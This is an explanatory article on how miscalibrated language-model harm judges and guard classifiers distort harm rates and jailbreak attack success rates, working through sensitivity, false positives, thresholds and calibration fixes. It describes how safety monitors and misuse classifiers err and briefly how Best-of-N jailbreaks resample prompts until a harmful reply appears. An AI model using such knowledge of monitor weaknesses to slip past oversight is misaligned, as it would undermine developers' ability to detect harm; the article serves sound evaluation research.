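# How miscalibrated harm judges distort aggregate safety statistics

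## What a harm rate is and how a judge produces it

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that are harmful. Developers publish harm rates when they release a model, researchers publish them when they test an attack or a defence, and companies track them to see how people misuse a product. For example, a developer might report that 3% of responses were harmful, or a researcher that 65% of attacks succeeded. People usually read only a small part of the outputs behind these figures, if any. Instead, they rely on a *harm judge*, a language model or trained classifier that decides whether a response or conversation is harmful under a stated definition, or estimates the probability that it is. The published rate is calculated from the judge's verdicts, so it includes the judge's mistakes.

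Evaluation results like these inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built.

### What the number refers to

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, applies two questions from biology journal clubs to AI safety evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? For a harm rate, answering the first question means specifying a population of items, a definition of harm, a unit of counting and a share. The true share of harmful items in the population, or prevalence, is θ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, insist on separating θ from the number an experiment reports. That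 number is only an estimate, produced using a judge that stands in for the true criterion for harm.

The population can be a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test prompts. HarmBench, a common one, has a test set of 400 harmful requests. A rate on HarmBench describes how a model handles requests of that kind, not how often real users send them. The population can also be a batch of red-team attempts, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The share that a judge counts as harmful is then the *attack success rate*. A company can also sample production conversations, the ones its customers have with the model. On a platform where many people see the same item, the population may be views, so that widely seen items count for more.

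Some items may not belong in the population at all, so they are worth checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A high "harm" rate on such a list may reflect little more than the model's helpfulness.

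A harm rate also depends on how a study defines harm. A dangerous question can get a harmless answer, so *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which introduces a Chinese-language safety benchmark, separates risky queries from unsafe responses. Studies also differ on which responses count as harmful. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for willingness to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to class incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that most evaluations reduce safety to a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, and splits it into several criteria instead. People disagree about where to draw the line between safe and harmful, but a harm rate requires one, and moving it changes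 θ even when the model stays the same.

Harm rates can be hard to compare because researchers count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues show that "attack success rate" usually means the share of attack goals reached, not the share of individual attempts that succeed, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one published comparison, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack drew 392 responses per prompt and counted as a success if the best-scoring one passed the judge, while the older attack drew only one response per prompt. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Even a perfect judge would not have made the two percentages comparable, because they measure success over different numbers of tries.

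Changes in a rate also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that an update had cut by 65–80% the responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. A 70% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3% or from 0.10% to 0.03%. A reader needs to know the starting rate, which conversations OpenAI sampled and what behaviour it desired.

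### Why people no longer read everything

ChatGPT produces too many conversations for people to review them all. More than one billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of employees who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

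Research studies can also produce more responses than people can practically grade, though on a smaller scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly perturbs a prompt and resamples until it gets a harmful response, with up to 10,000 tries per request. For the study's 100 requests, that could mean a million responses from one model. The paper calls human evaluation at such volumes "prohibitively expensive" and describes automated evaluation as the de facto standard.

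That alternative is called *LLM-as-a-judge*. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes it as giving a powerful language model written judging instructions and having it evaluate the outputs of other models. People check only a sample. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, switched from grading its AI agent's work by hand to using language-model graders that humans periodically calibrate.

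Safety papers now commonly follow this pattern. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one judge scored every response and a human annotator labelled 185 of them. The two agreed on unsafe compliance with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *When Safety Speaks a Language* checked 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language and found about 94% agreement. Items with both a judge verdict and a human label form a *labelled sample*, and they are the only direct evidence of how often the judge is wrong. High agreement on such a sample is reassuring about typical cases, but it does not by itself show that the overall harm rate is accurate.

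### From sample to rate

Evaluators start by sampling n items from the population. For a benchmark, they run the model on its prompts and collect the responses. For production traffic, they draw conversations from the logs.

Each item then goes into a judge prompt, which contains the definition of harm the judge will use. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes a prompt used for six benchmarks. The prompt assigns the model the role of a strict safety evaluator, includes the request and the response, and requires a label with a reason. The label is "yes" if the response gives harmful or actionable help with the request, and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. A trained classifier needs less instruction because it has learned its definition at least partly from labelled examples.

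A judge may not follow a rule in its prompt. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a judge instructed to treat useless affirmations as harmless. These are replies that agree to help but then give nothing useful. The judge still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The judge outputs a score, s. Ideally, s is the probability that the item is harmful, but often it is a looser measure. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) requires only that higher scores go with a higher chance of belonging to the class in question. If a judge's scores meet only this requirement, an item scored 0.8 is more likely to be harmful than one scored 0.6, but its probability of being harmful need not be 80%.

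A threshold turns the score into a yes/no verdict, and a verdict of "harmful" is called a *flag*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used StrongREJECT, a judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and classed every response above 0.5 as harmful. The paper also applied a threshold to its human labellers' ratings, counting 3 or above on a scale from 1 to 5 as harmful. Some judges give only the verdict, as in *Safety Mid-Training*, and their threshold is implicit in how the model interprets words like "strict" and "too vague". Others combine several opinions, as in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, which takes the majority vote of three models.

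Last comes the aggregate, and there are two ways to compute it. The common one is to count flags. With a threshold t,

p = (number of items with s > t) / n

and p is the share flagged. Machine-learning researchers call this "classify and count". The other way skips the threshold and averages the scores:

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

*Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) uses Bella and colleagues' (2010) scaled version of this average and reports that it is more robust on small datasets.

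The mean score and the harm rate counted with a threshold can differ widely. If a judge scores 1,000 responses at 0.1 each and those scores are calibrated probabilities, about 100 of the responses are harmful. The mean score correctly puts the harm rate at 10%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the judge flags no responses, so the counted rate is zero.

### One judge on 100,000 responses

To define the usual measures of a judge's errors, suppose a model has produced 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, so θ is 1%. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones.

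| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* (Se), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged, here 96,030 of 99,000, or 97%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is 1 − Sp, here 3%. All three are calculated along the rows of the table, which group items by whether they are actually harmful.

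*Precision*, calculated down a column, is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 900 of 3,870, or 23%. The judge wrongly flags only 3% of harmless responses, but these outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so more than three in four flags are false alarms.

Precision this low turns up in practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 responses to attacks and plain harmful requests, all of which StrongREJECT had flagged, and found 1,437 of them harmful. That is a precision of about 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit its description of the human scores.)

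Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, because the judge flags more harmful and harmless content alike. *Who Judges the Judges?* found that different judges make this trade-off differently on the same adversarial material.

All of these measures also require knowing which items are harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each of its own conversations right after responding. Claude flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a judge, and the 78% excludes any harm that classifier misses, so the figure is not a true sensitivity.

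A judge is *calibrated* if its scores match how often responses are harmful, so that 30% of the responses it scores 0.3 are harmful. The table records only flags, so the scores here are hypothetical. If the judge had given 0.9 to every response it flagged, it would be badly overconfident, since only 23% of them are harmful. If it had instead given 0.233 to those 3,870 responses and 0.001 to the other 96,130, it would be calibrated, though no better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The mean score would then be 1%, which is the true harm rate. Counting flags from the same scores would give a rate of 3.87% with a threshold of 0.1 and zero with a threshold of 0.5.

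### Right about cases, wrong about the total

The judge in the table decides 96,930 of 100,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of almost 97%. For picking out conversations that a person should look at, it is quite useful: a reviewer who reads 3,870 responses instead of 100,000 will see nine tenths of the harm. As an instrument for measuring the harm rate it is poor. It puts the rate at 3.87% when the truth is 1%. (A judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and would report no harm at all.)

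An inaccurate classifier can also produce an accurate count. dos Reis and colleagues give the example of a classifier facing 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are positive. It misses 170 of the positives and wrongly labels 170 of the negatives as positive, so it is right only 77% of the time. It still counts exactly 1,000 positives, because the two kinds of mistake cancel. With the same error rates but a different mix of items, they would not cancel. The gap between p and θ depends on both error rates and on θ itself, which is unknown.

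A judge's count of harmful items is right when its false positives and false negatives are equal in number, but even an accurate judge can make more of one than the other. Developers mostly don't select for this balance. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) traces the weakness of classify and count, which labels each item and then counts the labels, to most classifiers being optimised for getting single items right. Estimating class shares has become its own branch of machine learning, called *quantification*. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), a shared competition in the field, describes it as different from classification in its goals, methods and measures of success.

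Similarly, a judge that gives scores can rank items by harm very well and still score all of them too high. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, removed parts of an automated grader's prompt to see what each part did. Removing the scoring rubric raised the average absolute error of the grader's scores by 0.084, but changed the correlation between its ranking and the reference ranking by only 0.003. The missing rubric would hardly have affected anyone using the grader to sort cases, but it could have shifted the average score considerably.

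Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people commonly report the raw share of positive verdicts, p, without a correction or a margin of error. When the judge's errors are at best partly known, a reader of a safety statistic needs to know how far the true harm rate, θ, can lie from the reported p or mean score, in which direction, and which measurements are needed to recover θ.

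## How errors in scores and flags add up to a wrong rate

A mean score and a count of flags can each give the wrong harm rate, for different reasons. Simple algebra gives the size of each error and shows why rare harms are so hard to measure.

### Averaging the scores

Take all the responses to which a judge gives the same score s, and write P(harm | s) for the share of them that are harmful. For a calibrated judge this share equals s. Every response belongs to exactly one such group, so averaging P(harm | s) over all responses gives the overall harm rate, θ. Averaging s over the same responses gives the mean score. With E[·] standing for an average over the population, the difference is

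E[s] − θ = E[s − P(harm | s)]

The bias of the mean score equals the average gap between the judge's scores and the true frequencies. Gaps can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. Suppose a judge gives half the responses a score of 0.1 when 20% of them are harmful, and the other half 0.5 when 40% are harmful. Every score is wrong by ten percentage points, but the mean score and the harm rate are both 30%.

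Expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary of miscalibration, averages the same gaps without their signs. For this judge it is 0.1. Signed gaps can cancel and unsigned ones can't, so the bias is never larger than the ECE:

|E[s] − θ| ≤ ECE

The ECE limits the size of the bias but does not determine it. If the judge had scored both halves ten points too high, its ECE would still be 0.1, but the mean score would overstate the harm rate by ten points. The limit also holds only for the population used to compute the ECE. A low ECE on a benchmark where half the items are harmful does not guarantee a low ECE on ordinary traffic, where most responses are harmless and get low scores.

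If the true harm rate is 0.1%, even a judge with an ECE of 0.02 can have a mean score of 2.1%, which is 21 times the true rate.

Small scoring errors are easy to overlook, since nobody would object to a score of 0.02 on a harmless recipe, but they add up over many responses. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.02 to 99,000 unremarkable responses, of which only 99, or 0.1%, are harmful. It gives 0.9 to another 1,000 responses, of which 900 are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated on those. The true harm rate is 1.0%, but the mean score is 2.9%. The entire excess of about 1.9 points comes from the unremarkable responses, which the judge overrates by an average of only 0.019.

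Scores can also run too low. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, warn that a standard classifier tends to overestimate the probability of the more common class. When harm is rare, that class is "harmless", so this would push the mean score down. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias to know its direction. Card and Smith recommend training a classifier in the usual way but choosing its settings by calibration on held-out data, instead of by how well it labels single items. They don't optimise for calibration alone, because a classifier that gave every item the overall share of positives in its training data would be perfectly calibrated on that data but couldn't tell items apart.

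### Counting the flags

A judge's flags come from two places. Harmful responses make up a share θ of the population, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The share flagged is the sum:

p = Se·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)

If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones will flag 3.87% of all responses, 0.90% correctly and 2.97% wrongly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call this link between the true rate and the measured rate the classical misclassification relationship.

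Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = FPR·(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)·θ

This is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses. The two are equal, and the count is right, when the true rate is

θ* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − Se)

For the example judge, θ* is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%. When the true rate is below that, the judge overstates harm, because false alarms on the many harmless responses outnumber misses on the few harmful ones. Above it, the judge understates harm. Lee and colleagues derive the same crossover for judges that grade answers as correct or incorrect. Their example judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75%.

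This point differs a lot between judges. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content on average and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign content and missed 54% of harmful content. Their errors would cancel at true rates of about 91% for Llama and 16% for OLMo. If half of a collection were harmful, the measured rate would be 88.5% with Llama and 28% with OLMo. If 1% were harmful, it would be 85% with Llama and 10% with OLMo, so OLMo would overstate the rate about tenfold despite missing more than half of the harmful content. These calculations use averages over several benchmarks, and both error rates varied between benchmarks.

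The 3% false positive rate in the running example is optimistic. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 language models judge conversations between people and AI companions, and measured how often each model found harm in harmless ones. The false positive rates ranged from 3% to 90%, with a median of 26%, and only four models were below 10%. A judge with the median rate would report a harm rate of 26% for a set of such conversations that contained no harm.

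The formula also matters when showing that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's error rates to convert a limit on true failures into a limit on judged failures. With the example judge, a limit of 1% becomes 3.87%. A model exactly at the true limit would fail badly if the evaluator compared its flag rate with 1%.

### Why improvements look smaller than they are

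The formula for p can also be written as

p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ

The expected reported rate can't fall below FPR, however safe the model becomes. Above this floor, it moves by only Se − FPR points for each point that θ moves. For the example judge, the floor is 3% and the slope is 0.87.

Suppose a developer halves the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. The judge now flags 0.45% + 2.985%, or 3.44% of responses. The reported rate has gone from 3.87% to 3.44%, so a 50% improvement looks like an 11% one. How much of an improvement disappears depends on where it starts:

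| True harm rate | Reported rate | Reported fall if the true rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 47% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 37% |
| 1% | 3.87% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3.09% | 1.4% |

The distortion is mild in percentage points, since a true fall of 0.5 points is measured as 0.435. But false alarms add noise as well as raising the measured rate. With 5,000 responses from each model, a perfect judge would measure the fall from 1% to 0.5% as 2.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. With the example judge, the fall would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be luck. An evaluator using that judge would need about six times as many responses to detect the improvement as clearly as with a perfect judge.

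A change in the judge can also make a model look safer when it isn't. If the false positive rate fell from 3% to 2% and the model stayed the same, the reported rate would drop from 3.87% to 2.88%. This 26% drop is more than twice as large as the one from actually halving the harm. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported progress may come from judge errors in this way.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudden shift of this kind, in the other direction, at MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind a judge that checked answers for factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed, not the accuracy of the answers. A shift that large at least prompts an investigation. A judge update that changed the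 false positive rate by one point probably wouldn't, even though one point can be more than the true rate of a rare harm.

### Rare harms

Claude's self-assessment, the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, has a lower false positive rate than any judge in *AICompanionBench*. Suppose its reported rates of 78% detection and 1% false positives are accurate, and that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the system flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The 10,770 flags give a reported rate of 1.08%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. If the number of harmful conversations halved, the reported rate would fall only to 1.04%.

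Catching more of the harm would not make the measured rate more accurate. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Anthropic tested self-assessment on models of four sizes. At the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The largest is much better at spotting misuse, but if the true harm rate were 0.1%, the two models would produce measured rates of 1.02% and 1.10%. The better detector would be slightly further from the truth because it adds more true detections to a total that false alarms have already made too large.

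The calculation is only an illustration, because the 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not with people. If that classifier misses some kind of harm, conversations of that kind are treated as harmless, and flagging them counts as a false positive for self-assessment. Self-assessment also learned from a stronger model, so it may miss the same harms as that model, and comparing it with a similar model would not reveal this. The true sensitivity could be lower than 78%, and the true false positive rate could be above or below 1%.

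Self-assessment can still be a good monitor despite these errors. According to 凤凰网, the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. Scattered false alarms matter less there because reviewers look for accounts where flags cluster. But they matter a great deal if someone divides the number of flags by the number of conversations and calls the result a harm rate.

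Over six months, MagicSchool ran 2.5 million automated evaluations for problems ranging from unsafe advice to cut-off answers, and found 140,000 failures, a raw rate of 5.6%. A second language model then re-examined every failure and could not corroborate 94% of them. Counting only the corroborated failures, the rate is about 0.3%. That isn't the true rate either, because the second model also makes mistakes and never saw the failures that the first judges missed. Still, Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that false positives are the main problem for a mature product, because real failures become rare and, with a false positive rate of even 1%, false positives far outnumber the real failures.

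A benchmark can hide this problem by including far more harm than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tries to avoid that by calculating each model's precision as if 8% of cases were harmful, its estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. At 8%, the example judge would report a rate of 10%, and 72% of its flags would be correct, compared with 23% at a true rate of 1%. Precision therefore depends on the assumed rate as well as the judge. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that 8% describes what users ask and is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

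### Any flag out of many

Many attack studies give the attacker several tries at each goal, and count the goal as reached if the judge flags any of the responses. Every extra try is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge's mistakes on different responses are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N harmless responses is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᴺ

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, its errors are independent, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any attempt. With 100 attempts per attack, a model that never produced anything harmful would get an attack success rate of about 63%. With 10 attempts, the rate would be about 10%.

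Misses can't offset the false alarms because they don't grow along with them. If the judge overlooks a harmful response, it can still flag one of the many other responses to the same request, rightly or wrongly. The share of individual responses that the judge flags doesn't have this problem, since for a harmless model it stays at 1% however many attempts there are.

In practice a judge's mistakes are not independent. A judge that wrongly flags everything about poisons, for example, raises many false alarms on a few goals and none on the rest, so the success rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the judge gets either all or none of the responses to a goal wrong, the rate stays at 1%. Real studies fall between independence and this extreme, and an evaluator can estimate where by having people read the flagged response for each goal counted as a success.

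Running several judges on one response raises the chance of at least one flag, just as running one judge on several responses does. MagicSchool ran 21 evaluators, each looking for a different kind of failure, on 2,482 synthetic test cases. Each evaluator flagged 7.7% of cases on average, but 84% of cases got at least one flag. The median evaluator flagged 1.9%, while one that looked for shallow answers flagged 55%. The team confirmed 24 of the 4,002 flags.

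The company's fix included the opposite rule for most evaluators, so a response now fails only if the same judge fails it on all of several runs (up to five). This rule, less strict instructions and a different set of judge models together cut the number of flags to 88, of which 43 were correct.

Requiring unanimity lowers sensitivity too. Three independent runs of the example judge would unanimously flag only 73% (0.9³) of harmful responses, and almost no harmless ones. A true rate of 1% would be measured as 0.73%, so the judge would understate harm instead of overstating it. Runs of one model on the same text tend to repeat the same mistakes, so requiring unanimity would actually reduce both sensitivity and false flags by less than this. MagicSchool checked for lost sensitivity with 570 synthetic failures, and its evaluators caught all of them. But the team had designed those cases to be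 unambiguous, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the result does not estimate how many failures the evaluators catch in general.

### Moving the threshold

An evaluator who finds too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but will then miss more harmful cases. Anthropic describes making the opposite tradeoff for the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5. It set them to block a wider margin of borderline requests than for earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests so that it could be more confident of catching harmful ones. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, have noticed people using the default threshold of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.

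Suppose the example judge could run at three thresholds, with the error rates below. The last three columns give the rate it would report at each of three true rates.

| Threshold | Se | FPR | Errors cancel at | True 0.2% | True 1% | True 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 8% | 73% | 8.18% | 8.89% | 12.45% |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 23% | 3.17% | 3.87% | 7.35% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.44% | 1.00% | 3.79% |

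At the high threshold, the judge reports the correct rate when the true rate is 1%, because the 30% of harmful cases it misses are offset by an almost equal number of false alarms. When the true rate is 0.2%, it reports more than double that, and when the true rate is 5%, it reports too little. If an evaluator tunes a threshold until the count matches a known rate, the count will still be wrong as soon as the rate changes.

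The high threshold is still the best of the three for measuring a rare harm. Its floor is only 0.3%, and a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.5% would show up as a 35% improvement instead of 11%. For a system that has to stop harmful requests, the low threshold may well be better, since it lets through 3% of them while the high one lets through 30%. This is a good reason to be wary of harm rates taken straight from a product's safety filters. When a company sets its filters cautiously, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, their flag count becomes a worse estimate of how much harm there is.

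### Counting or averaging

Averaging the scores avoids the need for a threshold, and it gives the right rate if the scores are calibrated. With miscalibrated scores, it can be less accurate than counting the scores above a threshold. The judge that scored 99,000 unremarkable responses at 0.02 had a mean score of 2.9% when the true rate was 1.0%. Counting its scores above 0.5 would have given 1.0%, because its 100 false alarms almost exactly matched its 99 misses. Miscalibrated scores can also distort the rates of common harms. In one simulation, they gave a rate of about 40% when the true rate was 20%.

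The choice of estimation method may hardly matter when what is being measured is common and the classifier is reasonably good. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated what share of 168 summaries by paid online workers came from a language model. Counting the summaries that a classifier scored above 0.5 gave 33.3%, averaging its calibrated scores gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4%. The two-point difference was unimportant because each estimate had a margin of error of at least five points either way. But adding two points to a harm's true rate of 1% would triple the reported rate. The agreement between the estimates doesn't show that 35% was right, since all three relied on the same classifier.

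Another weakness of calibrated scores is that they are calibrated for a particular harm rate. The example judge's calibrated scores are 0.233 for every response it flags and 0.001 for the rest, which average to the true rate of 1%. If the harm rate halves to 0.5% and the judge still flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones, it flags 3,435 of 100,000 responses, of which 450 are harmful. A flagged response now has a 13% chance of being harmful, but its score is still 0.233. The mean score is 0.90%, so a 50% drop in harm looks like a 10% drop, slightly less than the 11% drop that counting flags would show.

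## Where a judge's probabilities come from and how accurate they are

An evaluator can get a number between 0 and 1 from a language model in several ways, but none guarantees that the number is the probability of harm. Different methods can also give different numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse.

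### Five ways to get a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw value, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If a judge has to answer "unsafe" or "safe", an evaluator can take the logits of those two tokens and ignore the rest:

s = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 3 in favour of "unsafe" gives a score of 0.95, and a difference of 6 gives 0.998.

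In practice, this score clusters near 0 and 1. The clustering is strongest when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge reaches the answer token. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one such judge's scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the judge kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

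Many commercial models do not offer token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations.

Another way to get a probability is to ask the judge how confident it is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues showing that models mostly state a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually a multiple of five. For rare harms, this rounding alone can badly distort the estimate. If the judge calls every ordinary response harmless with 95% confidence, the mean estimated probability of harm is 5%, but if it rounds up to the next multiple of five, 100%, the mean is zero.

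A judge can also grade harmfulness on a rubric, say from 1 to 5, and the evaluator can rescale the grade to between 0 and 1. The result looks like a probability, but it mixes up how bad a response is with how likely it is to be harmful. A response that is certainly somewhat harmful and one that may be either dangerous or harmless could both get a 3, which rescales to 0.5. Grades also cluster on a few whole numbers. G-Eval spreads them out by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, so a judge that gives 60% to grade 3 and 40% to grade 4 produces a 3.4. That rescales to 0.6, which is still a measure of severity.

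Running the judge several times and taking the share of "harmful" verdicts measures how consistent the judge is, not how often it is right. When Na regenerated the same judge's reasoning, two runs on the same input disagreed for only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images, so the share would be 0 or 1 for nearly every item. The judge was wrong much more often than its runs disagreed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was about 79% on text responses.

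The last method is a panel vote, where the score is the share of judges who call a response harmful. Three judges can produce only four scores: 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If all three call a response harmless, it scores 0, as though harm were impossible. A score of 0 is reasonable only if the judges rarely make the same mistake.

### Why judges are too sure of themselves

Classifiers become overconfident partly because of how they are trained. Each training example has a yes/no label, and the usual training loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the verdict was already right. A model that can fit all its training examples can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain about them. It is then just as certain about new examples, even though it gets more of them wrong.

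Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, also blame the narrowness of the task. *Guard models*, language models trained to label requests or responses as safe or unsafe, usually learn to predict a single verdict token. They can do this by picking up on a few telling phrases and ignoring the rest of the text. The team tested guard models on XSTest, a benchmark in which many harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, showing them each prompt a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly 1 when an alarming phrase appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse the verdict.

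*Hearsay or Fact?* cites theoretical work showing that if training marks a general-purpose model's answers only as right or wrong, the model scores higher by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

A judge's probabilities also depend on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. Lek and colleagues trained their own guard model on equal numbers of each, and converted its output to a probability by assuming that both are equally common. If such a model gives a response a score of 0.9, the odds of harm under that assumption are 9 to 1. In traffic where only 1% of responses are harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

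### Measuring calibration

To check a judge's calibration, an evaluator needs a labelled sample of responses. The evaluator usually sorts the responses into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with the share of its responses that are harmful. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the mean score. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident judge's points fall below it at high scores and above it at low scores.

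ECE condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n responses,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean score in b − share harmful in b|

The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With a single bin, it is the difference between the mean score and the harm rate, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. With many small bins, chance produces gaps even for a perfectly calibrated judge. If a bin holds ten responses, each with a 50% chance of being harmful, the share that turns out harmful will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points on average. Some studies use bins of equal width, and others, including Hsiao's, put an equal number of items in each bin.

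Many studies also compute a different ECE, which compares the judge's confidence in its verdicts, harmful or harmless, with the share of verdicts that are correct. This ECE can be zero even when the mean harm score is biased. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in every verdict. It flags half the responses, of which 80% are harmful, and passes the other half, all of which are harmless. Since 90% of its verdicts are correct, this ECE is zero. But its harm scores are 0.9 for the flagged responses and 0.1 for the rest, so they average 50%, while the true harm rate is 40%. Only the ECE that compares harm scores with the frequency of harm puts an upper limit on the bias of the mean score.

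The *Brier score* is the average of (s − y)², where s is the judge's score and y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. It doesn't require bins. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) shows how to split it into the average squared calibration gap and the uncertainty that remains even if the scores are calibrated. One judge can therefore have a better Brier score than another even though it is less well calibrated.

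When harms are rare, a judge's errors can badly distort the estimated harm rate while barely changing the Brier score. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that scores every response 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099. A judge that scores every response 0.03 estimates a harm rate three times too high, but its Brier score is only 0.0103.

### Repairing the scores

Evaluators can often improve a judge's scores without retraining it, by fitting a correction to a labelled sample. The three standard corrections differ in how much they can change:

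- *Temperature scaling* divides the score's log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), by one number, T. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5.
- *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all scores up or down.
- *Isotonic regression* fits any set of steps that never decreases as the original score rises. It is the most flexible, but it needs more labels because it can easily fit noise.

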